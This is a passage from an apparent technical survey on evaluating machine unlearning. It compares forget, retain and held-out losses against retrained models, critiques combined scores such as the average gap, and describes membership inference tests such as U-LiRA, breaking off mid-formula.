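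They found the same pattern in larger requests that they built by prompting language models for facts about the authors. When 91% of the requested facts were outside the training data, the retain loss rose by 3.53 from a starting value of 0.45. The retain loss rose by 0.31 when the share was 68% and by 0.11 when it was 54%. They sum the loss over the tokens of an answer instead of averaging it.

A request made up entirely of real training data can also do a lot of harm if gradient ascent goes far enough. In the paper's main comparison of gradient-ascent runs, such a request left the retain-set probability at 0.331, while the request with 91% never-seen facts left it at 0.527. The run on real training data also lowered the forget-set probability further, to 0.303 compared with 0.540.

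### Why a low retain loss can hide overfitting

The retain loss is a poor check on methods that train on the retain set. Fine-tuning minimizes this loss directly, so a low value afterward mostly confirms that the training worked. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates training, which reduces the error on a particular finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces the expected error on the distribution those examples came from. The retain loss measures the error on the finite set, and the held-out loss estimates the expected error on the distribution. If fine-tuning improves the retain loss but not the held-out loss, the model is overfitting.

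Suppose the original model has a retain loss of 0.020 and a held-out loss of 0.40. After many rounds of fine-tuning on the retain set, the retain loss is 0.005 and the held-out loss is 0.55. The model has become worse on held-out data, which you couldn't tell from the retain loss alone. Held-out accuracy may also miss the change, because an overfitted model often makes the same mistakes with more confidence.

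A wide gap between retain loss and held-out loss also weakens privacy, because it makes retained examples easier to recognize as training data. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, ran membership inference tests on both the forget set and the retain set after every pass of unlearning. With a method that fine-tunes on the retain set while confusing the model about the forget set, the forget set became harder to detect and the retain set easier, which they attribute to the intensive fine-tuning. They had deliberately overfitted their models until training accuracy was about 30 percentage points above test accuracy, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that SCRUB and a method based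 on sparse models each made more than half of the retained datapoints easier to detect.

Retraining can widen the gap too, so a wider gap than the original model had doesn't prove that the unlearning method is at fault. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) used retraining as the unlearning method on CIFAR-10. A membership inference test recognized 80.27% of the retained images as training data before retraining and 90.87% afterward. This percentage covers only retained images, so it would also rise if the test had begun labeling more images of every kind as training data. Still, the result is a reason to compare the gap with the retrained model's rather than the original's.

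### Held-out loss as a stand-in for the retrained model's forget loss

The held-out loss can also be used to estimate the retrained model's forget loss without retraining. It takes almost no computation to measure, and the two losses should arguably be about the same.

1. The forget set and the held-out set are random samples from the same distribution.
2. Neither set was in the retrained model's training data.
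3. A model has the same expected loss on any two random samples from one distribution, provided that neither was in its training data.
4. Therefore the retrained model's expected forget loss equals its expected held-out loss.

In symbols, with L_F for the forget loss and L_H for the held-out loss:

E[L_F(A(R))] = E[L_H(A(R))]

When the forget set is random, held-out loss is a good estimate of the loss a retrained model would have on the forget set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues removed a random 5,000 of 40,000 training images and retrained a ResNet-18 on the rest. They measured accuracy, not loss, and the retrained model got 86.32% on the forget set, 85.91% on held-out images and 100% on the retain set. The 0.41-point difference between the forget set and held-out images could easily be due to sampling alone.

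But the conclusion is about the *retrained* model's held-out loss, which is as unavailable as its forget loss. In practice, people measure the held-out loss of the original or the unlearned model, so they also need to assume that it is close to the retrained model's. In the same experiment, the original model's held-out accuracy was 89.87%, and using that as the target would have stopped unlearning about 3.5 points too early. The retrained model had fewer images to learn from and trained for 35 passes through the data instead of 50. The assumption is safer when the forget set is small. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) removed 100 images from CIFAR-10, and the held-out error was 14.4% for the original model and 14.6% for the retrained one.

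**Removing a whole class** makes the first premise false. If the forget set is every training image of one class, the retrained model never learns to give that label, so it gets all of those images wrong. Golatkar and colleagues measured a forget-set error of 100% and a held-out error of 21.1% in this case on CIFAR-10. A tenth of the held-out images belong to the removed class, so they account for 10 of those 21.1 points, and the error on the other nine classes is about 12%. Using only held-out images of the removed class restores the argument, because the retrained model gets all of those wrong too. But the original model's loss on those images can't serve as a target, because the original model learned the class.

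The held-out set needs to match the forget set by class even when only part of a class is removed. In Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the original model's test accuracy ranged from 78.3% for cats to 96.2% for automobiles, so a held-out set with all ten classes would give the wrong target for a forget set of cats. Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images from a single class. The retrained model's error was 19.3% on those images and 14.6% on the mixed held-out set.

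**Data chosen by users** breaks the first premise in a way that is harder to repair, because people who ask for deletion are not a random sample of the people in the data. Suppose a model predicts age from photographs, and older people both ask for deletion more often and have faces whose ages are harder to predict. The retrained model's forget loss will be higher than its held-out loss. An evaluator who knows everyone's age can choose held-out photographs with the same mix of ages, but can't match people on a trait that nobody recorded. *Challenging Forgets* shows that selection can move the target a long way even when the examples look ordinary. Retrained models made no errors at all on its deliberately chosen forget set.

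**Duplicates in the retain set** leave the second premise literally true, but the retrained model has in effect seen the forget-set examples that have copies there. The argument still holds if examples were assigned to the forget and held-out sets at random, because about the same share of each set will have copies in the retain set. It no longer holds if someone has removed held-out examples that resemble the training data, which is good practice for most other purposes. Suppose the retrained model has a loss of 0.40 on examples without copies and 0.002 on examples with them. If a tenth of the forget set has copies, the correct forget loss is 0.36, but the cleaned held-out set gives a target of 0.40.

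Exact copies aren't required. According to *Dynamic Graph Unlearning* (2024), many retained links with the same pattern can be enough for models that predict new links in a changing network.

Held-out loss is not a useful target for a single datapoint, even though a single datapoint satisfies all the premises. The conclusion is about an expected loss, which for one randomly chosen datapoint is an average over all the datapoints that might have been drawn, not the loss expected on the one that was. In the earlier examples, the retrained model's loss was 0.002 on the near-duplicate photograph and 3.912 on the mislabeled cat, so no single held-out average can be right for both. If losses vary between datapoints with a standard deviation of 1, the average over a forget set of 10,000 will typically be within about 0.01 of its expected value, but the loss on one datapoint will typically be off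 by about 1.

### Comparing errors on the three sets

Golatkar and colleagues compared unlearning methods with a retrained model on all three sets, using error rates instead of losses. The results below are for 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class and a small convolutional network, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Forget-set error | Retain-set error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
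| Retrained | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Negative gradient | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

The negative-gradient method reverses the gradient for the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set. Fisher noise, one of the paper's own methods, adds random noise to the parameters, with more noise on those to which the retain loss is less sensitive.

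Fisher noise does best on forget-set error, coming within four points of the retrained model, while the other three methods leave it unchanged from the original model. But Fisher noise also makes errors on 8% of the retain set, where the retrained model makes none, and its held-out error is about five points too high. Some of its forget-set errors must come from this general damage. Fine-tuning does very well on the retain and held-out sets, and did not overfit by this measure, but its forget-set error is the same as the original model's.

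Matching a retrained model on all three error rates doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the data. When Golatkar and colleagues removed a whole class, one of their baselines replaced only the final-layer weights for that class and left the rest of the network unchanged. Its errors were 100% on the forget set, 0.0% on the retain set and 21.0% on held-out images, compared with 100%, 0.0% and 21.1% for the retrained model.

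Error rates also don't measure how confident the model is. Golatkar and colleagues therefore looked at the entropy of the output probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. The original model was very confident on the forget set, and the retrained model was less so. After training with random labels, the entropy for the deleted images was concentrated near its maximum, but the entropy for images outside the training data was not. Someone looking at the outputs could pick out the deleted images more easily than before unlearning. Golatkar and colleagues call this the *Streisand effect*, because trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

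The warning also applies to losses. Giving ten labels equal probability produces a loss of 2.303. If ordinary held-out images mostly have losses near zero, with a few much higher, then a cluster of forget-set images at exactly 2.303 stands out, even if the forget set's average loss is right.

### How SCRUB uses held-out error to choose a checkpoint

The SCRUB rule described earlier, which is to go back to the saved model whose forget-set error is closest to the final model's held-out error, applies the stand-in argument. Kurmanji and colleagues give the held-out set the same mix of classes as the forget set, so if the forget set contains only class 0, they keep only held-out examples of class 0.

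The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten as much as it can, so if it gets a held-out example right, it must be generalizing from the retain set. The matching deals with the problem of classes, and using the final model's error handles the removal of a whole class, because by then the model should also fail on held-out examples of that class.

They tested the rule on a ResNet-18 that had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images from one class, using a membership inference test whose ideal accuracy is 50%. The test's accuracy was 65.3% on the original model, 78.0% after SCRUB, 58.7% after returning to the checkpoint the rule chose, and 54.0% on the retrained model. SCRUB alone had therefore made the deleted images easier to detect than they were in the original model. In the three other settings reported alongside this one, the rule kept the final model. They expect the rule to matter most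 when the forget set is a small part of a class, because the retained examples of that class then keep the held-out error low, and the forget-set error must be lowered to match it.

The rule depends on SCRUB not having damaged the final model beyond making it forget. If SCRUB has made the model worse on the whole class, the final model's held-out error is too high, and so is the target. Extra training on the retain set at the end of the run reduces this risk but doesn't rule it out. The rule also sets one target for the whole forget set, although Hayes and colleagues found that examples are forgotten at different rates. A checkpoint that is right on average can therefore be too early for some examples and too late for others. They tried a simple way of giving each example its own stopping point, but it did not improve privacy.

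### Membership inference tests on losses

A membership inference test can detect some differences that a comparison of two average losses misses. The basic version from Kurmanji and colleagues works like this.

1. Compute the unlearned model's loss on every example in the forget set and on equally many held-out examples.
2. Train a simple classifier on part of these losses to tell which set each one came from.
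3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can't separate the two sets. The classifier can learn to identify forgotten examples by either unusually low or unusually high losses. SCRUB scored 78.0% because its losses on forgotten examples were unusually high.

Hayes and colleagues describe several versions of the test, and a good score does not mean the same thing in all of them.

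| The classifier learns to separate | Evaluators then apply it to | They count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set from held-out set | Other examples from both sets | 50% accuracy |
| Retain set from held-out set | The forget set | The same result as for the retrained model |
| Retain set from held-out set | The forget set | As many examples as possible called "not training data" |

The version in the last row rewards overshooting, because an example with a very high loss looks nothing like training data. A score of this kind made the random-labels models in *Challenging Forgets* look so successful.

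The version in the first row relies on the stand-in argument and has the same weaknesses. If the forget set is harder or easier than the held-out set, the classifier can separate the two even for a retrained model, which was trained on neither. It is therefore safer to compare the classifier's accuracy with its accuracy on the retrained model than with 50%. In the settings that Kurmanji and colleagues tested, accuracy on retrained models ranged from 48.7% to 55.0%. Part of that spread is probably due to chance, because with 50 forgotten and 50 held-out examples left for step 3, the standard error of the accuracy is five percentage points.

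A score near 50% is weak evidence of success, because a classifier that guesses at random would also score about 50%. Hayes and colleagues call tests that use one decision rule for all examples *population* tests, and argue that they overstate how much privacy unlearning provides. Some examples are much harder than others, so a loss of 0.5 may be suspiciously low for one photograph and suspiciously high for another.

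In an extreme case, a population test can miss that an unlearned model has the wrong loss on every example in the forget set. Suppose that half of the forget set is easy and half is hard, and that the retrained model has a loss of 0.01 on each easy example and 3 on each hard one. The held-out set has the same mix. Now suppose an unlearning method raises the loss on every easy example to 3 and leaves every hard example fully memorized, with a loss of 0.01. In both sets, half of the losses are 0.01 and half are 3, so the averages agree and no classifier that sees only the losses can do better than 50%.

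Real results are less extreme but go in the same direction. Hayes and colleagues applied a population test to image classifiers that had to forget 200 CIFAR-10 images of one class. The test's accuracy was over 78% without unlearning and below 55% after SCRUB or the sparsity method, which looks like nearly perfect unlearning. Separate tests fitted to each example detected far more of the remaining influence.

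## Reading the three losses together against a retrained model

The table below gives invented losses for a ten-class image classifier. The forget set is a random sample of the training images, and the last four rows are possible results of unlearning.

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good match | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
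| Overshoot | 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Collapse | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| No forgetting | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Because the forget set is random, the retrained model's forget loss is close to its held-out loss. An unlearning method should raise the forget loss by the memorization gap of 0.53 and leave the other two losses unchanged.

The good match comes within 0.01 of the retrained model on all three sets, while the "no forgetting" model has barely moved from the original. If a higher forget loss counted as better, the collapsed model would rank above the good match. The retain loss shows the collapse but not the overshoot. The overshoot's retain loss equals the retrained model's, and its held-out loss is only 0.02 higher. Without the retrained model's row, the overshoot would look like the best result in the table, but its forget loss of 6.0 means it gives the right label a probability of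 about 0.0025, forty times lower than a blind guess would.

Suppose that every image in the forget set has a near-duplicate in the retain set, so the retrained model's forget loss is 0.06 instead of 0.58. The "no forgetting" model is then within 0.01 of the retrained model on all three sets, and the "good match" model's forget loss is 0.51 too high. The four candidates' losses are the same as before, so no rule that uses only those losses can give the right verdict in both cases. Using held-out loss as the target for forget loss doesn't help either, because the target would still be about 0.60 rather than 0.06.

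The worst-case forget sets in *Challenging Forgets*, on which retrained models made almost no errors, are a real example of this. The target can also differ between ordinary forget sets. When Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison for ten random forget sets, the retrained models' error on them varied from one set to the next, so a model retrained without one forget set is not a safe reference for another.

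Real differences can be much smaller than the invented ones. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) made GPT-2, a small language model, unlearn passages of text. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so the approximate losses below are the natural logarithms of their figures.

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss | Held-out loss |
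|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 4.15 | 4.04 | 4.15 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 4.07 | 4.04 | 4.11 |

Fine-tuning left the forget loss 0.08 below the retrained model's. That could be chance, because the spread in the retrained models' perplexity corresponds to about 0.09 in loss. Comparing the losses within each model is more informative. The retrained models have equal forget and held-out losses. After fine-tuning, the forget loss is still 0.04 below the held-out loss and slightly closer to the retain loss, so the model fits the deleted passages better than text it has never seen.

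### What an average gap hides

Many papers reduce the comparison with a retrained model to a single number. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, introduced one that they called the "disparity average". Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, called it the average gap, the name that stuck:

average gap = (|Δ forget| + |Δ retain| + |Δ held-out| + |Δ membership|) / 4

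Each Δ is the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model, in percentage points. The first three are differences in accuracy, not loss. The fourth is the difference in the share of the forget set that a membership inference test classifies as "not training data". *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the average gap as the measure that recent work uses to compare methods, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses it as a final score.

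In the invented table, with the retrained forget loss at 0.58, the three loss gaps average 0.01 for the good match, 0.18 for no forgetting, 1.81 for the overshoot and 1.89 for the collapse. The good match has the lowest average, as it should. But the overshoot, which is wrong only about the forget set, has nearly the same average as the collapse, which is useless on everything, and the model that has forgotten nothing has a much lower average than either.

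Published results show the same problem. The figures below are percentages for a ResNet-18 after unlearning a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would change if the forget set were missing, and applies that change.

| Model | Source | Forget-set error | Retain accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Called "not training data" | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
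| Retrained | Jia and colleagues | 5.41 | 100.00 | 94.42 | 13.12 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | Jia and colleagues | 7.54 | 93.31 | 89.28 | 10.04 | 4.26 |
| Influence unlearning | Jia and colleagues | 2.03 | 98.26 | 91.33 | 5.07 | 4.07 |
| Retrained | Fan and colleagues, *SalUn* | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | Fan and colleagues, *SalUn* | 0.69 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 |

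The three unlearned models have nearly the same average gap. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, gradient ascent raised the forget-set error above the retrained model's, but the model also got 6.69% of the retain set wrong. Its errors were almost as common on the retain set as on the forget set, so most of them probably came from general damage to the model. Influence unlearning did less damage but left the forget-set error below the retrained model's.

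In the *SalUn* experiment, gradient ascent hardly changed the model. The earlier paper used the same method, dataset and network and reported almost the same average gap, but its run changed the model too much. The two groups presumably ran gradient ascent at different strengths.

A method can get a fairly low average gap by barely changing the model, because two of the four terms measure only whether the model still works. In *SalUn*, fine-tuning left the forget-set error at 0.63%, far below the target of 5.24%, but had an average gap of 3.78. Random labeling came closer to the target, with an error of 7.61%, but had an average gap of 7.15, mostly because the membership term was off by 24 points.

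The *distance D*, from *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, has only two terms:

D = |forget accuracy − retrained forget accuracy| + |retain accuracy − retrained retain accuracy|

D leaves out held-out accuracy and the membership test, so it can't reveal overfitting. Like the average gap, it discards the sign of each difference. A D of 0.10 can mean that the model undershot, that it overshot, or that it matched the retrained model exactly on the forget set but damaged the retain set. The paper calls the equal weighting a choice and advises reporting the parts of any combined score as well.

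Accuracy scores also don't show which examples a model gets right. Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly can fail on different questions, so that one is right and the other wrong on as many as 40. *Designing to Forget* (Zheng, Tai and Yeh, 2026) sets the stricter goal that the unlearned model's output be close to the retrained model's on every input.

The product score that Zhao and colleagues used, the Tug-of-War score, has the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues calculated a version of it for twelve unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, and SalUn scored 0.95 out of 1, among the best. They also ran a membership inference test designed for unlearning. It uses many trained models to estimate the losses to expect on each example if a model had unlearned it and if a model had never trained on it. The test identified SalUn's forgotten examples with 92% accuracy, compared with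 70% for fine-tuning, which had a worse Tug-of-War score of 0.90. A more ordinary membership test, not designed for unlearning, reached only 52% accuracy against SalUn, so SalUn would have passed it.

### Three checks before unlearning

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, a 2026 audit by Khan, Laga and Sohel, is the fullest test of how forget accuracy relates to the retrained model. They fine-tuned three models that answer questions about images, namely LLaVA, BakLLaVA and a version of LLaVA built on the language model Qwen. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from two public collections, MMBench and ScienceQA, with 100 as the forget set and 900 as the retain set. Fine-tuning changed only added parameters, about 0.1% of the total. To produce the retrained models, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same checkpoint with the same recipe, but used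 only the 900 retained questions.

Before any unlearning, Khan and colleagues checked three things that can invalidate an experiment without causing an error message.

- **There must be something to forget.** They required the gap of 15 percentage points described earlier, nearly equal retain accuracy in the original and retrained models, and no forget-set question with a duplicate in the retain set. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each one with the options in a different order. A random sample of 1,000 rows would have put a copy of about half the forget set into the retain set.
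- **The scoring must separate right answers from wrong ones.** One lenient rule accepts any answer that contains the right letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, this rule gave an untrained model 0.87 for the right letters and 0.84 for wrong ones. Applied to the fine-tuned models, it shrank the gap between original and retrained accuracy on MMBench from 0.18 to 0.04, which would have suggested that there was nothing to forget.
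- **The code must do what it is supposed to do.** They put known mistakes back into the training code one at a time. With correct code, accuracy rose 31 points more on forget-set questions than on held-out ones. Training for only one pass through the data reduced that to 2 points, and computing the loss on the question as well as the answer reduced it to −4. Both runs finished normally. Two other suspected mistakes turned out to be harmless.

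Five of the six combinations of model and dataset passed. Qwen on ScienceQA missed the required gap by one point, and Khan and colleagues left it out instead of relaxing the rule. They also dropped MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark about fictitious people, because the original model answered only 19% of its forget-set questions correctly and the retrained model 6%. That gap of about 13 points was too narrow to rank unlearning methods with 100 questions.

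### Why lower forget accuracy reverses its meaning

Khan and colleagues tested six methods: gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, random labels, SalUn, gradient difference and negative preference optimization. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent. Negative preference optimization replaces plain ascent with a gentler objective, and here it also included training on the retain set. They ran each method for one pass through the data at three learning rates (the size of each training step). They used three unlearning seeds for LLaVA and BakLLaVA and one for Qwen, which produced 234 unlearned models.

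The target for forget accuracy was the retrained models' 77–85%, not zero. For LLaVA on MMBench, forget accuracy was 99% for the original model and 81% for the retrained one, so a perfect unlearning method would have made the model answer 18 fewer of the 100 forget questions correctly. Retain accuracy should have stayed near 96%.

Khan and colleagues called a model healthy if its retain accuracy was at least 0.70, and collapsed otherwise. Among the 170 healthy models, those with lower forget accuracy tended to have a smaller D, with a rank correlation of +0.47. (A rank correlation is +1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) Among the 64 collapsed models, those with lower forget accuracy tended to have a *larger* D, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99.

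The reason is easy to see from three invented models with LLaVA's targets on MMBench.

| Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.00 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 + 0.46 = 0.87 |

Forget accuracy starts above the target of 0.81, so unlearning moves the model closer to the target until accuracy falls below 0.81, and any further drop moves it away again. Most healthy models were still above the target. The collapsed models were far below it, with an average forget accuracy between 0.30 and 0.42, and their retain accuracy had fallen too.

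Pooling the two groups gives a correlation of −0.51, but this figure depends mostly on how many collapsed models the sample includes. Someone who knew only this figure might conclude that high forget accuracy is a good sign, but that rule is no more reliable than its opposite.

Part of the pattern follows from the definition of D, which uses forget accuracy as one of its two components. The evidence for healthy models is also uneven, since the correlation was clearly different from zero in only two of the five combinations. But the correlation stayed positive when Khan and colleagues set the threshold for a healthy model anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80.

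### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

A comparison at one learning rate can give the opposite ranking from a comparison at another. For LLaVA, these methods had the smallest D:

| Learning rate | Closest on MMBench | Closest on ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | SalUn | Random labels and SalUn (tied) |
| 0.00003 | Gradient difference | Gradient difference |
| 0.0001 | Fine-tuning on the retain set | Fine-tuning on the retain set |

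Most methods barely changed the model at the lowest rate, so the most forceful ones came closest to the target. Every method except fine-tuning overshot the target at the highest rate. Fine-tuning probably did best at that rate because it never trains directly against the forget set.

The usual ranking of methods by low forget accuracy therefore works at the lowest rate but fails at the highest. At the lowest rate, its correlation with the ranking by D was +0.87 on MMBench and +0.96 on ScienceQA. At the highest rate, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.87, so the order on MMBench was exactly reversed. Random labels had the lowest forget accuracy at all three rates, but at the highest rate this method was also the farthest from the retrained model on MMBench, with a D of 1.49. With a D that large, its two accuracies can only have added up to about 0.28, compared with 1.77 for the retrained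 model.

A range of rates that is safe for one model may harm another. At the lowest rate, random labels and SalUn were the best methods for LLaVA but had already collapsed the Qwen model. The same effect may explain why gradient ascent landed on opposite sides of the target in Jia and colleagues' work and in the *SalUn* paper. A fair comparison would show each method at several strengths, with the retrained model's accuracy marked on the same scale.

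### Matching the scores without matching the model

Unlearning should at least move a model closer to the retrained one. Khan and colleagues checked this for the 170 healthy models by comparing each with the original model, before any unlearning. Measured by D, 132 of them (78%) had moved closer to the retrained model.

They then compared activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. On the forget-set questions, 159 of the 170 models (94%) had activations farther from the retrained model's than the original model's were. The other 11 were closer by at most 2.2%, while the typical model was 13–31% farther away. Results were mixed when they compared the probabilities given to each answer, with 65 models closer to the retrained model than the original was.

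The measurement shows that the methods reached about the right accuracy without making the original model more like the retrained one. It doesn't show that 94% of the models still contained the forgotten data. The original and retrained models shared 900 of their 1,000 training questions and one training seed, so they started out unusually similar. Almost any further training might have moved the original model away from the retrained one, whether or not it removed anything. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that activation distance tends to grow with the size of an update.

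Answers to held-out questions, which no model had trained on or unlearned, suggest the same thing. Among the healthy models, those with lower forget accuracy agreed less often with the retrained model's answers, and the correlation between forget accuracy and agreement ranged from +0.68 to +0.89 across the five combinations. So the models that scored closer to the retrained model on the forget set tended to behave less like it elsewhere.

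The membership inference test was no better as a guide, because its results had no consistent relation to D. For BakLLaVA on MMBench, its advantage in separating the forget set from other questions was 0.19 for the retrained model and 0.01 for the original, where zero means no separation. Preferring the model with the lower score would have meant choosing the original, which had forgotten nothing.

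### Reordering the answer options

A model might memorize that the answer to a question is "B" without learning the fact behind it. Khan and colleagues tested this by moving the options to different letters. For LLaVA and BakLLaVA, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the original and retrained models shrank from 18–21 points to 5–11, because the original model got worse while the retrained model did as well as before. Much of what the original model had memorized, and therefore much of what it could forget, was tied to the order of the options.

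They therefore trained new LLaVA models with each question's options in several orders, and held out the reversed order as a test. The gap was now 14 points even with the options reversed, so these models had memorized something closer to the content. Khan and colleagues then made 36 unlearned versions and looked at the forget-set questions that each answered wrongly in the original order. On ScienceQA, the unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly when the options were reordered, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%.

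The ScienceQA result suggests that unlearning sometimes suppressed an answer in one format without removing the knowledge. But the comparison is fragile, because the retrained model got only 18 of the 100 questions wrong and its 6% is one question out of those 18. If its true rate were also 25%, a result that low would happen about 4% of the time.

The small forget set limits the other results too. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about four percentage points, so small differences in D mean little. Each combination also had only one original and one retrained model, both trained with the same seed. Another seed might have given a different target, and without a second retrained model we can't tell how much of the activation distance is ordinary variation.

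All three models belong to one family, and all the forgotten material came from fine-tuning. The audit measured accuracy instead of loss, so it could miss changes in confidence.

### Separate limits on each loss

Instead of adding the gaps together, an evaluator can set a limit for each one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, did this with losses. They fine-tuned small language models on 1,000 records and then tried to remove the influence of 200 of them. They expressed each change in loss as a fraction of the memorization gap:

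shift on a set = (unlearned model's loss − original model's loss) / memorization gap

A shift of 1 on the forget set means that the forget loss rose by exactly as much as retraining would have raised it. An unlearned model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. The shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set.
2. Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on the retain set and on the held-out set, which allows a rise in loss of about 0.095.
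3. A membership inference test can't separate the forget set from comparable records that the model never trained on.

For the third condition, they use the *AUC*, the probability that the test ranks a random record from one set above a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does not separate the two sets, and they accept values between 0.45 and 0.55. They also reject any run in which training broke down numerically.

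Applied to the invented table at the start, with its gap of 0.53, the first two conditions work out as follows.

| Model | Shift on forget set | Shift on retain set | Rise in held-out loss | First two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | pass |
| Overshoot | 11.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | pass |
| Collapse | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.70 | fail |
| No forgetting | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | fail |

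The overshoot passes because the shift on the forget set has a minimum but no maximum. Only the membership test would detect it, since the model's losses are much higher on the forget set than on comparable unseen images. Adding an upper limit on the shift would easily fix this.

Dividing by the memorization gap can also make a model fail over a tiny difference in loss when the gap is small. In the near-duplicate version of the table, the gap is 0.01. The "no forgetting" model has the ideal shift of 1 on the forget set, but its retain loss differs from the original's by 0.01, so its shift on the retain set is −1. The model fails even though all its losses are within 0.01 of the retrained model's. Gulati and Wunder don't calculate the shift when the gap is below 0.001, but even a gap of 0.01 can be too small.

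The membership test also needs checking against retrained models. On one collection of book excerpts, the AUC for retrained models was 0.12 with one language model and 0.26 with another, far outside the accepted range, although the retrained models had never been fine-tuned on the forget set. The comparison records came from a different group of books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused records from the same source as the forget set, the AUC for the second model rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this change after seeing the problem, and only for that model.

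On a collection of research abstracts, the membership test was valid, and the retrained model met every condition with all three training seeds. No tested version of SCRUB, negative preference optimization, or gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set did. Four of the seven tested strengths of gradient ascent had an average AUC in the accepted range, but all four raised perplexity on the retain set at least twelvefold, a rise in retain loss of about 2.5 or more, which ruined the model.

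Averaging over seeds can also turn failures into an apparent success. At another strength of gradient ascent, the averages over three seeds met the first two conditions, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. Gulati and Wunder therefore judge each saved model separately, and a method passes only if all its models pass.

Forget-set loss can rise even when nobody is trying to remove anything. When Gulati and Wunder gave the original model a routine update on 200 new records, its forget-set loss rose by 13% of the memorization gap for the abstracts and 6% for the books. Their retrained reference model had fewer records to train on, so it took 150 training steps, while the original fine-tuning took 186. Some of the gap between the two models may therefore come from the shorter training rather than the missing data.

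## Testing one datapoint across many trained models

Suppose the forget set consists of two photographs from the earlier examples, the typical cat and the cat mislabeled "dog". An unlearning method raises the loss on both to 1.98.

| Photograph | Original model's loss | Retrained model's loss | Unlearned model's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.001 | 0.051 | 1.98 | Overshoot |
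| Mislabeled cat | 0.001 | 3.912 | 1.98 | Undershoot |
| Average | 0.001 | 1.98 | 1.98 | Match |

The unlearned model matches a retrained model's average loss on the two photographs, but not its loss on either one. It gives both recorded labels a probability of about 0.14, while a retrained model would give them 0.95 and 0.02.

Comparing the losses one photograph at a time reveals the error, since each is off by 1.93. But a single retrained model is an unreliable reference for a single photograph, because another training seed would give a somewhat different loss. Much of that variation averages out over thousands of examples, but with one datapoint we can only average over models. The tests below therefore involve training many models with the datapoint and many without it, then comparing the two distributions of outputs.

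### Every datapoint has its own target

An unlearning method has no access to the loss each datapoint would have after retraining. Georgiev and colleagues named this the missing targets problem. It also affects the retain set. Most methods are designed to hold the retain loss steady, but retraining can raise the loss on a retained photograph if the photographs most similar to it were in the forget set.

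Georgiev and colleagues tested SCRUB's effect on individual datapoints using CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each of several randomly chosen images, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the outputs of retrained models, then tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that distribution as SCRUB ran. For many forget-set images, the likelihood rose and then fell because SCRUB pushed the output past its target. The likelihood peaked at different times for different images, so no single stopping point suited them all.

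### How U-LiRA works

Evaluators use U-LiRA, a membership inference test from Hayes and colleagues, to judge whether a model was trained on a particular datapoint and then unlearned it, or was never trained on it. The test has a separate decision rule for each datapoint. It adapts LiRA ("likelihood ratio attack"), which targets ordinary trained models.

1. Draw a training set that contains the datapoint and train an original model on it.
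2. Unlearn the datapoint, and record the probability that the unlearned model gives to the right label.
3. Train another model on the same data without the datapoint, and record its probability too.
4. Repeat with fresh training sets until there are many probabilities of each kind.
5. Rescale every probability p to a score s = ln(p / (1 − p)).
6. Fit one Gaussian to the scores from step 2 and another to those from step 3.
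7. Compute the score of the model under test and compare the heights of the two curves at that score.

If u is the height of the "unlearned" curve and v the height of the "never trained" curve, the test assigns the datapoint a membership probability of

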